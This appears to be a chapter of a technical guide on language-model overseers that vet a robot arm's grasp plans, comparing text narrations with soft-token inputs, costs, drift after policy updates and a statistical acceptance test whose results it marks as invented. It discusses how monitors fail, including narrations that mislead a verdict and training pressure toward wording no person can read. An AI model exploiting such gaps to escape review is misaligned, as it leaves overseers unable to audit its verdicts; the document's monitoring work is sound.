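Suppose that the user wants the chips intact, and that plan 4 will take the bag by the middle. The narrator gets it wrong and writes:

> Plan 4: The gripper takes the bag by its top edge and lifts it.

**The verdict comes from the text alone.** The overseer receives the instruction and six sentences, picks plan 4, and the chips break. The transcript contains everything the verdict was based on, so a reviewer can see that the choice was sensible given a false sentence. To confirm that this sentence led to the choice, the reviewer can change "top edge" to "middle", rerun the query, and see whether the overseer picks another plan.

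If the world model has a decoder, the reviewer can look at the images it predicted for plan 4 to find out where the false sentence came from. If they show a middle grasp, the error came from the adapter or the narrator. If they show an edge grasp, the world model's prediction was wrong and the narrator reported it accurately. Wu and colleagues show a case of a wrong prediction, in which the world model predicted that the arm would lift a cup by its handle, but the real arm knocked the cup over.

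If the overseer writes the narrations and then its verdict in the same response, the soft tokens are still in its context, so the verdict can depend on them directly as well as on the narrations. The transcript looks the same as before, but it no longer contains all the input to the verdict.

This can save the chips, because the soft tokens for plan 4 may still indicate a middle grasp and lead the overseer to reject the plan despite its own sentence. If the narrator makes this mistake in 100 runs and the overseer rejects the plan in 40 of them, a text-only verdict might have let those 40 bags be crushed. But in each of those 40 runs, the reviewer finds a sentence about the top edge followed by a rejection that nothing in the text explains. In the other 60, the reviewer can't tell whether the overseer relied on the false sentence or misread the soft tokens in the same way. Correcting the sentence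 and rerunning the query doesn't settle this, because the soft tokens also affect the new answer. The reviewer would need the stored vectors and a swap test.

An engineer who wants both benefits can ask for two verdicts in separate queries, one based on the narration alone and one based on the narration and the soft tokens. If the verdicts disagree, the narration has probably omitted or misstated something, and a person can check the plan before the arm moves. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both verdicts depend on the same world model and adapter.

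Even a complete written input doesn't explain why the model reached its verdict, and the verdict can be correct when the input is false. In the test on single bag plans, Wu and colleagues report that 70% of the narrations and 75% of the verdicts were right, so at least one correct verdict followed a false narration. An auditor who checks only the runs that ended badly would miss that false narration.

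The text can also stop being complete in practice if someone later trains the narrator on whether the final verdicts were right. That training would reward any wording that leads the judging step to the right answer, including wording that means nothing to a person. FOREWARN's training doesn't create this pressure, because the narrator learned only from human sentences. Keeping the describing and judging steps separate in training, as well as in the prompt, would continue to avoid it.

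## Choosing an interface and keeping it working

An engineer can settle most of the choice with five questions. The order matters, because an early answer can make the later questions irrelevant.

1. Are the questions about the policy known in advance? If so, and if labelled examples exist, a probe or a small classifier will probably do, without a language model.
2. Must a person be able to review each verdict? If so, the verdict should depend on text alone, though soft tokens can still help a narrator write that text.
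3. Can the engineer feed vectors to the language model at all? If not, the interface has to be text.
4. How fast must the answer come? None of the language-model overseers timed so far answers in much less than a second.
5. How often does the policy change? Frequent updates favour templates over adapters that take the policy's activations.

### When a classifier is enough

If the arm will only ever need to keep the chips intact, a classifier is a strong choice. In Wu and colleagues' test on single bag plans, the classifier rejected 11 of 13 bad plans, while the narrating overseer rejected 10. Both rejected the same number of good plans. When the instruction changed to holding the bag securely, the classifier accepted only one of eight good plans.

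The choice between a classifier and a language model depends on whether the standard for judging the policy changes. If there are only three fixed instructions, an engineer can train a classifier for each. A language model becomes worthwhile when users phrase their own instructions, or when someone wants to ask about a fault that nobody labelled. An engineer can also combine the two, using a classifier for the known faults and a language model for everything else.

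### Review and access

How much a reviewer needs to read depends on what the review is for. If someone has to approve or defend every verdict, the judge should receive only the instruction and the narrations. If people only investigate the occasional burst bag, stored vectors and swap tests may be enough, and the soft tokens can go straight to the judge.

Many strong language models are closed, meaning the developer offers them only as a service. Users can send text and often images, but they can't insert vectors or train an adapter through the model's weights. Harini and colleagues propose using their own chess model as a go-between that would take in the engine's soft tokens and answer a closed model's questions in words. They write that this gives closed models "indirect but faithful access" to the engine, but they report no test of it.

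In the chips example, the closed overseer might query the go-between about whether the gripper will press on the middle of the bag. Like any narration, the answer can be false or incomplete, and the closed model can't check it against the vectors. A go-between may be most useful for follow-up questions, which a fixed template can't answer, but it could easily produce a fluent guess when a question is unlike those in its training.

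The policy can also be closed, as when a manufacturer sells an arm controller without access to its activations. An adapter then has no input, but a world model may still be possible because it needs only the camera images and the proposed plans.

A text interface also makes it easy to replace the overseer. Harini and colleagues connected five large language models to the chess engine with the same tool and prompts, and none of them needed training. With soft tokens, each new language model needs at least a new adapter.

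### What the two interfaces cost

Harini and colleagues measured the resources their chess systems use at three sizes. The token counts include only the engine's output, not the language model's.

| Language model | Interface | Engine calls per query | Tokens per query | Seconds per query | Training (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Text | 3.4 | 510 | 1.4 | 8.8 |
| 4 billion | Text and soft tokens | 2.3 | 419 | 1.0 | 9.1 |
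| 8 billion | Text | 3.2 | 480 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| 8 billion | Text and soft tokens | 2.1 | 382 | 1.2 | 16.8 |
| 14 billion | Text | 2.9 | 435 | 2.2 | 21.4 |
| 14 billion | Text and soft tokens | 1.9 | 346 | 1.4 | 22.6 |

Soft tokens reduce total token use and running time only because the system makes fewer calls. Each call takes in 182 tokens with soft tokens, against 150 with text alone. At 2.9 calls per query, the 14-billion-parameter system would have taken in 528 tokens, more than the text-only system. The time per call is almost the same for both, about three quarters of a second at that size.

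Harini and colleagues attribute the lower number of calls to the richer information in each one, which is plausible. But an overseer for the arm might not choose when to query the policy. If a program supplies the state once per plan, the number of calls is fixed, and adding soft tokens to the text can only lengthen the input. Replacing the text with soft tokens would shorten it, since 32 tokens take up about a fifth as much room as the engine's reply.

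Using fewer soft tokens per call also reduces the total token count. An episode of the chess system took 1,180 tokens with 64 soft tokens per call, 920 with 32, and 790 with 16. The 16-token version scored nearly as well.

Harini and colleagues put the extra training compute at about 6% or less for every size, but their figures give 12% for the middle one. The reported hours also look too low, as does the figure for the adapter's first training stage. The hours would make more sense if they measured time on the whole cluster of 32 GPUs. If so, the comparison between the interfaces still holds, but training takes about 30 times more compute than reported.

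The robot figures show a much larger gap. Wu and colleagues report 3.7 seconds to choose among six plans when the language model narrates from soft tokens, and 22.0 seconds when it narrates from camera images and the plan as text. The faster system takes 0.1 seconds for the world model's predictions, 1.3 for the narrations and 2.3 for picking a plan. The slower one takes 19.7 seconds for the narrations and the same 2.3 for picking a plan.

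This is a poor estimate of how much text slows a system down. The slower system splits each camera image into patches and uses a token for each, while the faster one uses a single token for each predicted state. Wu and colleagues give this as part of the reason for the difference in speed. The slower system's training settings also list 4-bit weights, which save memory but can slow a model down if it also uses them when it runs. A short printout of the predicted states, which neither system received, would add very few tokens and might well be faster than the narrator.

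In the faster system, the judging step works entirely in text and takes more than 60% of the time. An engineer who needs a quicker answer should therefore start with that step, perhaps by asking for only the number of the chosen plan.

The arm's 64-step plan covers about 4.3 seconds of movement at 15 steps per second. If the arm waits 3.7 seconds for a verdict on every plan, the task takes nearly twice as long. Wu and colleagues suggest running the language model less often than the controller, training a smaller model to imitate it, or saving longer deliberation for the moments that need it. For the chips, the moment is just before the gripper closes. A sudden slip requires a response within a fraction of a second, so a probe or a force sensor has to handle it.

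### After a policy update

A template keeps working after an update as long as the policy's outputs keep their meaning. If the new controller reports the gripper's opening as a fraction of its full width instead of in centimetres, the template will produce the wrong text without raising an error. The same can happen with chess engines. Harini and colleagues set theirs to report 100 times the expected result, from −100 for a certain loss to 100 for a certain win, while other programs report hundredths of a pawn. A score of 30 means a clear advantage on the first scale but a slight one on the second.

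An adapter learns what certain patterns of activation mean in one version of one network, and retraining can change those patterns even when the outputs look the same. When Harini and colleagues tried other chess engines, they trained a new adapter from scratch for each. They did not test an old adapter on an updated engine, so their study gives no estimate of how much an engine can change before its adapter stops working.

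Changing the policy has less effect on soft tokens from a world model, and their adapter can stay the same. But Wu and colleagues trained their world model partly on recordings of the old policy, so its predictions could be worse for movements that the old policy never made.

An update can also bypass the policy's activations. In the system by Yuan and colleagues, an extra network learns from a person's corrections while the policy stays unchanged, so the policy's activations could still indicate a grasp at the middle when the corrected arm reaches for the edge.

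The best evidence on reuse comes from natural language autoencoders. Blasi Núñez and colleagues took autoencoders trained on four language models and applied them to 20 lightly fine-tuned copies of each, which had learned to keep a secret word. They measured how far an update had moved an activation by

$$\text{shift} = \frac{\lVert h_{\text{new}} - h_{\text{old}} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h_{\text{old}} - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

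where both activations come from the same input and have the same length after rescaling. A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means a change as large as the usual variation between inputs. The table gives the median shift on prompts about the secret word, and the average change in the fraction of variance explained (FVE) on those prompts and on neutral ones.

| Original model | Shift, secret-word prompts | Change in FVE, secret-word prompts | Change in FVE, neutral prompts |
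|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.300 | +0.101 | +0.091 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.263 | −0.019 | +0.045 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.516 | −0.045 | +0.048 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.720 | −0.309 | −0.075 |

Three of the four autoencoders lost little or nothing. The gains are a little odd, since no autoencoder had trained on the fine-tuned copies. They may only mean that those copies' activations vary less, because the FVE here is always measured against the original model's variation. Llama's score fell a lot, but it started higher and ended up comparable to the original Qwen model's. The old autoencoder was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens.

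The shift was three to five times as large on prompts about the secret word as on neutral ones. A test on other objects could miss most of the shift, so an engineer who updates how the arm handles soft bags should measure it on images of soft bags. But the shift doesn't fully predict the damage. The larger Gemma model had a substantial shift and hardly any loss, while Llama lost more for each unit of shift than the other models.

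A good FVE after an update also doesn't show that the descriptions are still correct. Suppose again that the arm's activations have two numbers, 3 or −3 for the height and 1 or −1 for the grasp, with 1 meaning the middle of the bag. After retraining, the grasp meanings are swapped, so 1 means the edge. The shift is 4/10 = 0.4, less than the larger Gemma model tolerated. The same four activations still occur, so the autoencoder reconstructs them as well as before, but every description now gives the wrong grasp. A light update probably won't swap the meanings like this, but training the policy again from scratch easily could. Only new runs with a known grasp would reveal the error.

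### Describing a policy that no longer exists

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a related danger inside a single model. The paper trains a language model to act as an observer that answers questions about its own behavior as an assistant, with the correct answers taken from samples of the original assistant. Because both roles share the same weights, training the observer also changes the assistant, so the observer might learn to describe an assistant "that no longer exists in the model".

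To prevent this, the researchers alternated the observer's training with steps that pull the assistant's answers back towards the original's. They report that the assistant kept its capabilities. It did change in some way, though, because every other monitoring method they tried worked better on average on the retrained assistant than on the original.

An overseer for the arm has its own weights, so training it doesn't alter the policy. But engineers will alter the policy, and the overseer's labels will then come from an older version. Suppose the old policy approached the bag from the left only before a middle grasp, and the overseer learned to write "middle" whenever it detected that approach. If the new policy approaches from the left for both grasps, the overseer will report a middle grasp even when the arm makes the other one.

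Old recordings can't fix this on their own. The engineer can run the new policy on the old camera images and collect its activations, but the new policy may plan a different grasp from the same image, which would make the old label wrong. The engineer therefore needs to label the new plans, in a simulator or on the arm.

### An acceptance plan for the bag of chips

All the results in this plan are invented, but the confidence limits are calculated from them using standard statistics. The overseer may miss at most 5% of the grasps that would crush the chips.

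In Wu and colleagues' test, the narrating overseer missed 23% of bad bag plans, but there were only 13 such plans, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 5% to 54%. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 5%, the engineer needs to test the overseer on 59 faults with no misses, 93 with at most one, or 124 with at most two. The first figure is 59 because an overseer with a 5% miss rate would catch all 59 faults with probability $0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$. The larger tests are less likely to fail a good overseer. One that misses 1% of faults would pass the 124-fault test about 87% of the time, but the 59-fault test only about 55% of the time.

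If only 10 grasps in 1,000 crush the bag, waiting for 124 faults would take about 12,400 grasps, so the engineer has to cause faults deliberately. With soft tokens, if the engineer overrides the motors to force the gripper into the middle, the policy's activations will still represent an edge grasp, and no overseer could find the fault in them. It is better to draw many plans from the policy and keep the bad ones, or to train a faulty version of the policy on bad demonstrations.

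The overseers train only on middle grasps and good edge grasps. The tests add kinds of fault that were not in the training data, such as an edge grasp that closes too low, a drop from too high, and a gripper that presses the bag into the table. The engineer keeps the pressing fault for the final test.

The engineer compares three versions of the overseer, called arms. One receives a written summary, one receives soft tokens, and one receives both, as in the chess study. All three use the same language model and the same labelled runs. The engineer tests them on 60 faults and 300 good grasps.

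| Overseer | Faults missed (of 60) | Good grasps stopped (of 300) |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 9 | 6 |
| Soft tokens only | 5 | 15 |
| Text and soft tokens | 2 | 9 |

Because the overseers judged the same runs, the engineer should count the faults on which they disagree. Suppose the combined overseer caught eight faults that the text-only one missed, and missed one that the text-only one caught. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so the soft tokens probably help. A split of five to three could easily be chance, and the text-only overseer would then be the better choice because people can read everything it received.

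The engineer then tests only the combined overseer on 124 new faults, 31 of each of the four kinds. The test needs new faults because the combined overseer's earlier result was the best of three, and so partly luck. If the overseer misses two faults, its observed miss rate is 1.6%, with an upper 95% limit of 5.0%, so it passes.

The report should also give the misses for each kind of fault. If both misses were grasps that pressed the bag into the table, the rate for that kind is 2 in 31, or 6%, with an upper limit of 19%. The overall figure assumes that the four kinds are equally common, which is unlikely in real use. Since the overseer stopped 3% of the good grasps, it would stop about 30 good ones in every 1,000, or three for each real fault.

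**Repeating the tests.** After each policy update, the engineer should:

1. Print the summaries for 20 new runs and compare them with the video, to catch a changed unit or a missing line.
2. Measure the activation shift on a fixed set of camera images that includes soft bags.
3. Check on fresh labelled runs that a probe, or the narrator if there is one, still names the right grasp.
4. Repeat the swap test on new pairs of runs.
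5. Repeat the final test with at least 59 new faults from the updated policy.

The first four take little enough work to run at every update. If weekly updates make the fifth impractical on the real arm, the engineer can run it in a simulator and confirm fewer faults on the arm. Until the new version has passed, a person should approve the grasps, or the arm should keep running the old policy with the overseer tested for it.
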